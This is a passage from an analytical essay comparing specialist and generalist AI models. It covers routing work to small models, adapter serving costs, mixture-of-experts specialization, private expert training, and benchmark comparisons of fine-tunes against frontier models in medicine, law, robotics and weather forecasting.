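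The share of work that small models can handle depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, tested models from one family on search and coding. On tasks that took experts up to 6 seconds, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded about 90 percent as often as the 32-billion-parameter model, at about a seventh of the price per token. On tasks that took experts 12.5 minutes to an hour, the smaller model succeeded only about 21 percent as often. They then had the models bid for each task with a short plan, and picked the winner by estimated cost and quality. This cut costs by 35 percent compared with always using the largest model, and slightly increased the success rate.

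An even simpler method is to let the small model try first. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, simulated this with recorded attempts at fixing software bugs. The small model could solve 62 percent of the easy tasks but 2 percent of the hard ones. Trying it first, with a two-hour limit, used 16.4 percent less computing overall and 33.5 percent less on easy tasks, but the average task took 84.5 minutes instead of 41.6. Accuracy did not fall, but the simulation used the benchmark's own tests to decide when the large model should take over. A real user would often have no such tests, and would have to check the small model's work some other way or accept some of its mistakes.

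Choosing a model for each step can save more than choosing one for the whole task. In *AgentRouter*, Paul and Nandy (2026) trained a router on 50,000 labeled steps and cut costs by 72 percent compared with using a frontier model (one of the most capable available) for every step, while keeping 97.3 percent of the quality. *Dr. MAS* (2026) instead assigned fixed roles, with a 7-billion-parameter model checking the work and 3-billion-parameter models searching and answering. This cost 41.8 percent less than using the larger model in all three roles, with nearly the same performance.

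### Who should write the code?

The largest reported saving comes from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Wilson Lin, July 2026) describes how large groups of agents rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Planner agents divided the project and made the design decisions, and worker agents wrote the code. The run cost $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in both roles, and $1,339 with Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as the worker. Both combinations of models eventually passed every test.

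Nearly all of the difference came from the workers, which cost $9,373 in the first run and $411 in the second. The planners cost roughly $1,190 and $930. A stronger planner did not always make the run cheaper. Fable 5 cost slightly less than Opus as a planner, but its Composer workers used several times as many tokens, so the run cost substantially more.

This comparison doesn't show that the workers had to differ from the planner, because Grok 4.5 also passed every test while doing both jobs, at a cost between the two extremes. Cursor has an interest in the result because it sells Composer. Wilson Lin also describes Grok as "our" model, and The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* notes that Elon Musk's SpaceX recently bought Cursor's maker.

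Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found almost the opposite. Their agents had to reproduce a program they could run but whose code they couldn't read. The team's lead used Sol, the strongest of three GPT-5.6 models, and the workers used Luna, the cheapest. When Luna workers explored the program and planned, the team achieved 47.5 percent of the improvement an all-Sol team made over a single Sol agent, for 13.9 percent of the added cost. When Luna workers wrote the code, the team cost more than a single Sol agent and scored lower.

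Part of the disagreement comes from using "planner" for different roles. Cursor's planners make the decisions, while the Luna planners gather information for a Sol lead that makes them. Both studies therefore support using a strong model for the decisions, but they differ on whether a cheap one should write the code. This difference may arise because Cursor's workers had a long manual and detailed instructions. Consistent with this, Samway and colleagues found that implementation became the best stage to delegate on a benchmark that supplies the program's layout in advance.

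The baseline was a single agent, which is a cheaper alternative. All-strong teams cost three to seven times as much as one strong agent, so a mixed team can cost much less than an all-strong team and still be more expensive than one strong agent. Cheap workers also could not make up for a weak lead. A team led by the middle model, Terra, with Luna workers scored 10.3 percent below Sol working alone.

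*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared strong and cheap workers at the same total cost of $100, with GPT-5.5 assigning the work in both cases. When the task was to rewrite the version-control program Git in another language, GPT-5.4 mini workers scored 20.88 and GPT-5.5 workers scored 19.68. That gap is too small to mean much, because changing only the number of GPT-5.5 workers moved the Git score between 19.7 and 21.9 at an early point in the run, and most of the experiments were run once. The Git result does show that a cheap worker's lower price can make up for its lower ability on some tasks, though the GPT-5.5 workers did better at speeding up a small piece of code.

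### How small can a worker be?

In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) tested very small models as workers. A frontier model, GPT-6.1-Sol, wrote all the important code and delegated routine work, such as finding the relevant files and running tests. On 50 long programming tasks, Sol alone solved 29 at an average cost of $2.11. With a 27-billion-parameter helper, it also solved 29, at an average cost of $0.81 including the helper. With a 2-billion-parameter helper that fits on a laptop, it solved 30, and Sol's usage cost an average of $0.71, not counting the helper.

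Working alone on 30 of the tasks, the larger helper solved 5 and the smaller one solved none. A 2-billion-parameter model evidently has enough of a core to find a file and report what is in it, but not enough to repair a program. So the core in Drexler's argument has no single size. It can be tiny if a large model gives the instructions and checks the reports, but then the customer still pays for the large model.

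Gu and Lin also ran a version in which Sol's helpers were other instances of Sol, with the same instructions about delegating, which is the most important comparison for deciding whether instances should differ. Organizing identical instances better was enough alone to cut costs to 60 percent of the original, and the group solved 34 tasks. Replacing the helpers with the 27-billion-parameter model cut costs further, to 38 percent of the original, but the mixed pair solved only 29 tasks. The cost per solved task was about $1.86 for the identical instances and $1.39 for the mixed pair, roughly a quarter less. With only 50 tasks, the difference between 34 and 29 could be chance.

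The savings were smaller on short tasks and with a frontier model that already did less of the routine work. Opus 5.5's own bill fell only to 69 percent of what it was without delegation. Delegation also raised the median time on the long tasks from 25 minutes to 38 when the 27-billion-parameter model helped.

Many of the small models in these experiments are weaker generalists rather than specialists. The savings are evidence for using two or three sizes of model, each run as many identical copies. To justify training a hundred models for a hundred fields, a developer would need evidence that a specialist does better than a generalist of the same size.

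### The price of keeping many adapters

Adapters let a company keep hundreds of specialists while storing the base model only once. Total storage is the size of the base model plus the number of adapters times the size of each (*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, 2026). *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 200-billion-parameter model that takes up 200 gigabytes, with adapters of 2 gigabytes each. At those sizes, the base model and 500 adapters need 1.2 terabytes, while 500 separate models would need 100 terabytes.

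An adapter that small cannot add as much knowledge as a separate model could, so using adapters loses most of the extra capacity that Drexler wanted. Adapters also don't make the base model any cheaper to run, so they save money only when they let a small base do work that would otherwise need a larger one.

*How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) explains that an operator can run an adapter in two ways. Merging it permanently into the weights adds no computation per token but dedicates a full copy of the model to one specialty. Keeping it separate lets many specialties share the base model, even within the same batch, but adds a calculation to every token. *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) found that one separate adapter slowed a single request on an 8-billion-parameter model by 16 percent with weights stored in 16 bits, 26 percent at 8 bits and 43 percent at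 4 bits. The adapter's own delay hardly shrinks as the base model gets faster, so it takes up a growing share of the time. Tran and Yu's software removes much of this delay by running the adapter's calculations at the same time as the base model's.

Switching specialists mid-job can cost more than running them. Serving software saves intermediate results for text it has already processed, but results computed with one adapter generally can't be reused with another. Suppose a customs specialist hands a 200,000-token file to a payroll specialist. At the GPT-6.1-Sol prices that Gu and Lin used, reusing the saved results would cost $0.02, and processing the file again would cost $0.40. Two instances that share all their weights can reuse the saved results and avoid the larger charge.

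Finding the right adapter also takes time. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) describes a method that tests every adapter against the request, which takes 0.006 seconds per adapter, or 0.29 seconds for 48. At that rate, a thousand would take 6 seconds. Adapters of different sizes can also slow one another down. When Jaiswal and colleagues ran a small adapter alongside one 16 times its size, the small one's slowest responses took 84 percent longer to begin.

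Published tests provide little evidence of how well this works with thousands of specialists. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 systems for serving adapters and found that the median main test used only 20 adapters. Reported speed-ups over vLLM, a popular program for running models, range from a few percent to 57.9 times, but researchers set up vLLM in at least five different ways, so the figures can't be ranked.

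In practice, most requests use one of a few specialists or none at all. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports that 77.7 percent of requests to an image-generation service used no adapter, and that requests with one took 66 percent longer on average. The company that Jaiswal and colleagues studied had more than a thousand adapters in service, but during one week, the top five for one model in one region received over 70 percent of that model's requests there.

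Under the break-even rule, whether an adapter pays for itself depends heavily on how many queries it handles. Suppose a service handles a billion queries a year, with 72 percent going to five adapters and the rest spread evenly over a thousand others. At the illustrative saving of $0.002 per query, each of the five saves about $290,000 a year and recovers a fixed cost of $200,000 in a little over eight months. Each of the thousand saves about $560 a year, so unless its answers are also better, it pays for itself within a year only if it costs less than that to make.

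## Does mixture-of-experts routing create separate specialists?

A mixture-of-experts model, now the usual design for large language models, divides labor within a single set of weights, unlike adapters, which keep specialists separate on a shared base model. It contains many sub-networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Despite the name, an expert is one component of the model and can't do a job alone.

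### How the router works

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token individually. In a mixture-of-experts model, many feedforward networks (the experts) replace the single one, and a router chooses among them. Jacobs and colleagues proposed the idea in 1991, and Shazeer and colleagues used it to scale up deep networks in 2017.

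When a token reaches the layer, it takes the form of a list of numbers, h. The router multiplies h by a table of weights to get a score s for each of the N experts, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_N))

Only the k experts with the highest probabilities run. The layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its probability:

y = Σ p_i · E_i(h), summed over the top k experts

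Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. Their probabilities are 61, 22, 14 and 3 percent. If k is 2, only the first two experts run. If their outputs were single numbers, say 10 and 20, the layer would produce 0.61 × 10 + 0.22 × 20, or about 10.5. (Real outputs are long lists of numbers, and some models first rescale the chosen probabilities so that they sum to 1.)

The router selects experts separately for each token in each layer. OLMoE, a small open model, has 16 layers with 64 experts each and runs eight per layer for each token, so a token passes through 128 of the model's 1,024 experts.

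In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts not used for a given token take up memory but need no computing. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model that has 14 billion weights and uses 1 billion of them for each token, along with an ordinary model that also uses 1 billion. After both had trained on the same 130 billion tokens, the mixture-of-experts model scored 37.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the ordinary model scored 33.0 percent.

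### Why developers balance the load

Without intervention, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then get most of the training and improve, so the router chooses them even more often, while the rest learn little. Uneven loads also slow the hardware, because the experts often sit on different chips and the layer has to wait for the busiest one. Developers therefore usually add a penalty during training:

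L = N · Σ f_i · P_i

Here f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. With two experts and an even load, the penalty is 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the penalty is 2.

How much the load-balancing penalty discourages specialization depends on the text used to calculate it. Suppose one of two experts handles all of a computer program and the other handles all of a poem of the same length. The penalty is 1 when calculated over both texts together, because the load is even, but 2 when calculated for each text separately, the same as if one expert handled everything. Training software commonly calculates the penalty over a few texts at a time because each chip holds only a few.

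In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of balancing the experts' load over more text. In a model with 15 billion weights, balancing over 512 text sequences instead of 16 raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 48.1 to 54.3 percent, and raised the MMLU score by less than a point. The experts also became more specialized. With narrow balancing, no expert handled more than 15 percent of the tokens in math or code, but with wide balancing, many handled over 20 percent of the math tokens. A small random sample from the whole batch worked almost as well as the whole batch, so the benefit came from the variety of the text rather than the amount.

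These gains suggest that a model performs better when the router can divide work unevenly among the experts within a text, but they don't prove that specialization by subject is the cause. Loosening the constraint could improve routing in other ways.

*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes another method, which replaces the penalty with a bias added to each expert's score. The method lowers the bias when the expert is overloaded and raises it when the expert is underused. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) credits this method, used in DeepSeek-V3, with giving experts the most freedom to specialize. But Qiu and colleagues found that it too worked much better when they measured the load over many texts. Equal loads don't rule out sharp specialization in principle. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves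 that tokens can be divided equally among fully distinct experts, but not that ordinary training will find such a division.

### What the experts specialize in

When Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, the groups in their standard model were mostly grammatical categories, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A medical article and a film review both contain all of these, so each text's tokens were scattered across many groups.

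Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that individual experts perform narrow tasks. They gave a language model the 20 passages in which an expert had its largest effect and asked for a one-sentence description of what the expert does. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completes the jargon of role-playing games. An expert in Alibaba's Qwen3 responds to Iranian provinces and districts. A second language model could use the descriptions to identify, fairly reliably, which new passages had activated the expert.

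They also divided the vocabulary into 10 broad clusters and 5,000 narrow ones. In late layers, the words that an expert promoted stood out far more on the narrow clusters. If an expert covered biology as a whole, its words would stand out about equally on both, so the gap suggests that these experts have preferences narrower than a whole subject.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found a messier result, partly on the same model. For each expert, they identified the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted these features by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group, while 20 random features would span about 16.6 groups. Each expert's features spanned an average of 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so a typical expert does several unrelated jobs. Lasy and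 colleagues suggest that this reduces interference, because unrelated jobs rarely come up together.

Both studies may be right, because Herbst and colleagues described each expert from the passages where it had the most effect, while Lasy and colleagues looked at a wider range of reasons why the router chooses an expert.

Experts divide more clearly by language, but mainly in the early and late layers. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* that the middle layers of four models used similar experts for different languages, especially languages the model understood well. Steering these layers toward the experts used for the same task in English improved performance in other languages by 1 to 2 percent, while steering toward language-specific experts reduced it. The model therefore benefits from sharing middle-layer experts across languages,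 a case of transfer.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a few experts dominate regardless of subject. In the layers they highlight from three models, two to five experts received up to 70.5 percent of the router's probability. The top experts for different subject areas were nearly the same, with an average overlap of 0.87, where 1 means identical sets. But by default they measured only the last token of each input, and the inputs were mostly multiple-choice questions, which may look much the same in law as in chemistry. With balanced loads, four experts out of 64 would handle about 6 percent of tokens, so a share of 70 percent is unlikely to hold for text in general. Disabling the dominant experts in a single layer cut correct answers from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent in the examples given, but they did not disable random experts for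 comparison.

Experts rarely match subjects as people define them, partly because the router works from the model's internal representation of a token. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) show in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that tokens with similar representations go to similar experts, whatever makes them similar. They ran solutions to 30 competition math problems, written by 60 models, through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem written by two different models shared about 60 percent of their most-used experts, roughly the same as solutions to different problems written by one model. Routing apparently depended about as much on which model wrote a solution as on which problem it solved.

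Removing experts tests more directly whether they are separate. For each subject, Wang, Bhagia and Min kept only the 32 most relevant of the 128 experts in each layer and tested the model on that subject alone. Their standard model's score fell by more than 10 percentage points. They then trained a version called EMO, in which all the tokens in a document have to choose from the same pool of experts, though different documents can use different pools. Groups of experts for subjects such as health, news and politics emerged without anyone labeling the subjects. EMO's score fell by only about 1 point with 32 experts and about 3 points with 16.

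A developer can therefore create separable specialists inside a model, but has to train for them. The full EMO model scored slightly lower than the standard one on four of five sets of tests, by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The smaller versions need less memory but not less computation, because each token still passes through eight experts per layer.

### Division of labor inside one mind

Routing is good evidence that division of labor helps inside a model. It lets a model hold many more weights without running them all, much as a team in Becker and Murphy's model of teams can hold more skills than any one member has time to learn. Even an arbitrary division can work. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 result by Roller and colleagues in which assigning tokens to experts by a fixed random rule worked well.

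But a single model can have all these gains. Its experts are trained together and share the router and the attention layers, and every instance has all the experts. An instance working on customs and one working on payroll may just use the experts in somewhat different proportions.

Routing also weakens one argument for separate specialists. In the example based on Demirer and colleagues' model, specialists could be cheaper because the cost of a generalist included skills it wasn't using. In a mixture-of-experts model, unused skills take up memory but require almost no computing, and a busy service can spread the cost of that memory over many requests. The better routing works, the less a company gains by running a smaller model for each job.

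### Experts that start as separate models

Sukhbaatar and colleagues made three copies of Llama-2 7B and trained them separately on math, code and Wikipedia. The copies lost much of their ability outside those fields. The code model's score on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, fell from 58.5 to 29.9. The researchers then combined the three copies and the original into one model, using their feedforward parts as four experts in each layer and averaging the other weights. They then trained this model on all the data so that the router could learn to choose between experts and the parts could adjust to one another.

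The combined model averaged 47.9 across the tests, compared with 40.7 for the original. A model whose four experts began as identical copies and trained together throughout scored 47.3, with about 9 percent more computing. Separate training therefore improved the score only slightly, but the groups of machines training each copy don't need to communicate, which is a practical advantage.

The experts also weren't used strictly for their own fields. Without load balancing, the router used the math expert heavily and the code expert hardly at all. With balancing, the code expert was the most used for both code and math. In a short training run, balancing raised the score on one coding test from 19.5 to 27.4 but lowered the GSM8K score from 34.6 to 29.8, and the overall average didn't change.

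The final step requires one party to have everyone's data, and a bank with confidential loan files would refuse to share them. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. Each data owner starts from the same public model and puts two copies of its feedforward part in each layer as experts. The owner trains one copy on private data and keeps everything else from the public model frozen. The new expert learns to work with the public one, and since every owner does the same, the private experts become fairly compatible with one another.

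Each owner also trains one row of the router's table, starting from a numerical summary of its documents. A developer can then stack the rows into a complete router without seeing any private data. Private experts are never trained together, so the method lowers their scores slightly to keep the router from selecting them too readily over the public expert.

Shi and colleagues first tested this with public text plus three datasets that stood in for private ones: math, code and educational text.

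| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Best single expert (math) | 42.5 |
| Experts joined without training against the frozen public expert | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, with the router tuned on public text | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computing but half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, all the data and twice the computing | 51.5 |

Most of FlexOlmo's advantage over the public model comes from training its experts to work with the public expert. Joint training on all the data still scores 3.7 points higher, so keeping the data private lowers performance, although part of that gap comes from the extra computing used in joint training.

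The paper reports a 41 percent improvement over the public model, but its final version with eight experts has an average score of 52.4, only 24 percent higher than the public model's 42.4. That version also uses 20 billion weights per token, compared with 7 billion for the public model.

In FlexOlmo, a data owner can withdraw if the developer deletes the owner's expert and its row of the router. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. Deletion also removes the influence of the private data, because no other expert trained on it. In Branch-Train-MiX, by contrast, the final joint training spreads the influence of every dataset through the whole model. FlexOlmo's optional router tuning could still leave a slight trace, because it uses public texts chosen for their resemblance to the private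 ones. The owner also can't be sure that nobody kept a copy of the expert.

Some training data can leak while the expert is in use. Given the openings of 10,000 math documents, FlexOlmo reproduced a passage almost exactly in 0.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for a model not trained on them.

### How much difference between instances does this justify?

Instances have no reason to carry different weights under ordinary routing, but EMO makes it useful to leave some out when memory is scarce. A clinic's own computer, for example, might run only the health experts. Those experts can also be trained separately to some extent. When Wang, Bhagia and Min trained a set of 32 experts further and put them back, the full model improved, though it didn't match the smaller model on its own.

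FlexOlmo allows a larger difference between instances, since some can have private experts that others lack. This resembles giving them different adapters, but each expert has roughly 4 billion weights, more than half as many as the public model. The approach is useful when data owners don't permit their data to be pooled, since joint training did better when it could use all the data.

FlexOlmo's experts work together because their owners all start from the same public model and leave the shared layers unchanged, so none of this supports the idea that separate lineages can diverge freely. If the developer replaced that model with a better one, the owners would probably have to retrain their experts.

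## Where do specialist models outperform general ones?

Dividing work among experts inside a model improves it, but this doesn't settle whether a separately trained specialist outperforms a generalist. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does. The paper, coauthored by the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, calls for the field to stop aiming for general intelligence and build systems that quickly become superhuman at particular tasks. It argues that tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry should be handled by separate systems.

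One argument for specialist models is that resources are limited. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over an endless list of tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them. The argument draws on the "no free lunch" theorem from computer science and on ecology, where an organism with traits for many habitats never has the ideal combination for any one of them.

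### Do limited resources rule out a good generalist?

The "no free lunch" theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, states that no search method beats any other on average over all possible problems. A similar result holds for learning. Suppose a program sees nine binary digits and has to predict the tenth. Whatever the first nine are, one possible sequence continues with 0 and another with 1. A rule that always continues the pattern is therefore right for half of all sequences, and so is a rule that always breaks it. Specialists and generalists alike can beat chance only if their assumptions fit the problems they are given.

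The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a model that excels at every conceivable problem, but real problems are a tiny and orderly part of that set. Customs forms, court judgments and nursing notes all involve language, dates and quantities, so many of the same assumptions help with all of them. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a single model that excels at every job people pay for.

Whether a specialist outperforms a generalist also depends on how many tasks the developer cares about. Suppose a developer has 100 units of training for ten tasks, and the skills those tasks share take 6 units to learn. Ten specialists trained with 10 units each would have 4 left for their specialty, while a single generalist would have 9.4 for each task. But a laboratory that cares only about proteins can put all 100 units into one specialist, which should then be far better at proteins than the generalist.

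The comparison with ecology is weaker. A bird's one beak can't suit both seeds and nectar, but a model can store two skills and use whichever it needs. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for this. They expect a model specialized in proteins to beat one that also folds laundry, unless the second model "internally recovers specialization", for example by routing. They count mixture-of-experts models as evidence for their view, but when routing happens inside a model, its instances don't need to differ.

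The main practical example cited for specialization is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which was far more accurate than earlier methods. Its success shows how much a focused effort can achieve. But the earlier methods were also built for proteins, so we can't tell from this comparison how a generalist with the same budget would have done.

Goldfeder and colleagues also answer Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who accuse them of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis uses "general" for a weaker ability, which he thinks human brains have: learning any computable task given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that time and memory are always limited, and that within those limits people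 can handle only a tiny fraction of possible tasks. That is true, but it doesn't settle how many useful tasks one finite model can handle.

They also do not reject Sutton's bitter lesson. They argue that developers may need to know less and less about proteins, while their models still benefit from specializing in them. But their proposal starts with generic knowledge, which a model would learn from large amounts of unlabeled data before adapting to a task. They are therefore closer to recommending fine-tunes of a shared base model than entirely separate models.

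### When learning one task helps or hurts another

Training on one task helps another when both tasks would move the model's weights in similar directions. Suppose a model has two weights, and training on customs forms raises the first by 3 and the second by 1. If payroll would improve most from changes of 2 and 1, the directions agree (3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7), and the customs training also improves payroll, which is called transfer. If payroll would improve most from changes of −2 and 1, the sum is −5, and the customs training makes payroll worse, which is called interference. If the sum is zero, a small update from customs training has almost no effect on payroll.

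Similar tasks tend to pull a model's weights in similar directions. A larger model has more room to keep dissimilar tasks apart, because two random directions in a space of a million weights are almost perpendicular. Conneau and colleagues found both effects in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2020). When they added languages to a model of fixed size, performance on languages with little text improved at first, but beyond a certain number of languages, the model became worse overall. Using a larger model reduced this decline.

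The amount of data also matters, because training on related examples helps most when a task has few of its own. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes MedGemma, which Google made by training its general model Gemma 3 further on medical text and images. The researchers fine-tuned small versions of both models on three new medical datasets. MedGemma generally did better, especially when they used only a tenth of the data.

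The same training also caused some interference. The small MedGemma scored 64.1 percent on medical exam questions, up from 52.4 for Gemma 3, but its score on college biology fell from 77.8 to 70.8. The MedGemma models lost only a little on tests of general ability. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model that can read images did worse on medical text than the text-only version. This may be another case of interference, but they compared only one such pair, so the cause could be some other difference in training.

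### A hundred household tasks

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, compares a general robotics model with a set of specialists on 100 simulated household tasks, including installing a modem and cooking bacon. A single model trained on all the tasks completed 27.2 percent of 1,000 attempts. A bank of models, each trained on a subset of the tasks, completed 40.6 percent. The bank succeeded at least once on 80 of the tasks, and the single model on 70.

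The researchers caution that this gain has several causes. They used earlier evaluations to choose a model and its settings for each task, and this selection alone can raise the score. For example, two generalists might both succeed 30 percent of the time, one with 40 percent in the kitchen and 20 percent in the garden, and the other with the reverse. Picking the better one for each task gives 40 percent, though neither is a specialist. A fairer test would let the researchers choose among several generalists in the same way. The bank also had far more weights in total, with 25 models covering the first 50 tasks alone.

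The study also suggests that a good way to make a robot specialist is to train a generalist first. On a selection of 12 tasks, a model that began as a general vision-language model completed 13.3 percent of attempts after training. Teaching it first to predict robot movements raised this to 20.8 percent, and starting instead from a robot-control model trained on all 100 tasks raised it to 39.7 percent. Part of that last gain may come from extra practice, since the 12 tasks were among the 100.

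General models have become strong competitors in robotics. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* cites an evaluation on 42 robot tasks in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked above all 40 publicly available robot-control models, although it had trouble with precise and fast movements.

### Fine-tunes against their base models and the frontier

The cleanest way to measure what fine-tuning adds is to compare the fine-tuned model with its base model. Whether the fine-tuned model is worth using also depends on how it compares with the best general model available. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons for Chinese law in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*. They trained two small general models on 2.73 million examples from court documents and tested them on 3,462 real cases, with tasks such as finding the relevant statute and predicting the fine. The table shows their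 results alongside those for MedGemma.

| Test (scores out of 100) | Base model | Its fine-tune | Best general model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text, win rate against other models (Warner and colleagues) | Gemma 3 27B: 46.1 | 50.2 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 66.3 |
| Difficult medical questions (Sellergren and colleagues) | Gemma 3 27B: 15.7 | 25.7 | o3: 54.6 |
| Findings in chest X-rays (Sellergren and colleagues) | Gemma 3 27B: 26.2 | 49.9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 37.4 |
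| Chinese court cases (Hu and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B: 64.1 | 77.9 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 74.7 |
| Chinese court cases (Hu and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B: 33.7 | 64.5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 74.7 |

Every fine-tuned model beat its base model, but only two beat the best general model. On the difficult medical questions, MedGemma also used extra computation while answering, so training explains only part of its gain there. The X-ray comparison is fairer because MedGemma had not trained on any images from that collection. Its lead was even larger on retinal photographs, at 75.3 percent against 27.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it had trained on other images from the same source.

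The legal fine-tune gained most where its base model was weakest. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score for applying the right statutes from 31.5 to 68.9, above Gemini's 64.4. Its score for predicting the criminal charge was already 96 and barely changed. The other base model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved more in total but started so far behind that it still finished below Gemini, so a specialist needs a good base model as well as good data.

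The general model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning in the training examples. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) warns that a model trained on another model's reasoning cannot outperform its teacher. Hu and colleagues' results contradict this, since the student scored 77.9 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.8 on the same cases. The student also learned from the courts' actual answers, which did not come from DeepSeek-R1.

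Specialization may improve larger base models less. Baichuan-M3, a medical fine-tune of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had a slightly lower win rate than its base on questions with checkable answers (59.8 versus 60.3). It had a higher win rate than its base on open-ended medical tasks (56.8 versus 51.6), but GPT-5.2 scored higher than both (63.9).

Rankings that mix models of all kinds can be misleading about the value of specialization. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), commercial general models came first, open general models second and medical models last. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* likewise found that most medical models did no better than several general ones. According to the paper, this doesn't show that medical fine-tuning is ineffective, because the models also differed in age, size and overall ability.

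### Two studies of doctors' questions

In medicine, two 2026 studies reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence, a commercial AI tool that answers doctors' questions. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost far more often than it won.

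The other study came from Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) reports that general models beat OpenEvidence and a rival medical tool, UpToDate Expert AI, on two standard tests and on 100 questions from physicians. Twelve physicians graded the answers to those questions.

Each study took its real questions from users of the type of product that won. Feng and colleagues used questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence, while Oermann's study used questions from a hospital version of ChatGPT. Doctors may send each tool the questions it handles best. One physician told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. This probably explains only part of the disagreement, because in Feng and colleagues' study OpenEvidence also won on questions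 from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI created, though by a smaller margin (14.1 points).

Both studies have possible conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues and paid the physicians. Only about 1 in 80 of those it contacted completed the survey. OpenEvidence accuses Oermann's group of building a competing product, but Oermann stands by the study and its disclosures.

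Neither study shows that the specialists' lead comes from different weights. OpenEvidence is a finished product that combines a model with its own sources and instructions. The general models in Feng and colleagues' study could search the web but had little guidance on answering doctors. If sources and instructions account for the lead, copies of one general model could do as well when given the same ones.

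### Hurricanes and proteins

Specialist models have succeeded more clearly in weather forecasting. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). In the 2026 season up to September 6, the model predicted storms' paths up to 30 percent better at five days than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts did, and predicted their strength about as well, according to Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026).

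These comparisons are with other forecasts, so they don't measure the model's lead over a general model such as GPT-6. But forecasting has features that favor a specialist. The inputs are measurements of the atmosphere rather than text, the output is a set of numbers, and every storm provides a definite result to check the forecast against. A general model that needed a forecast could run the specialist as a tool.

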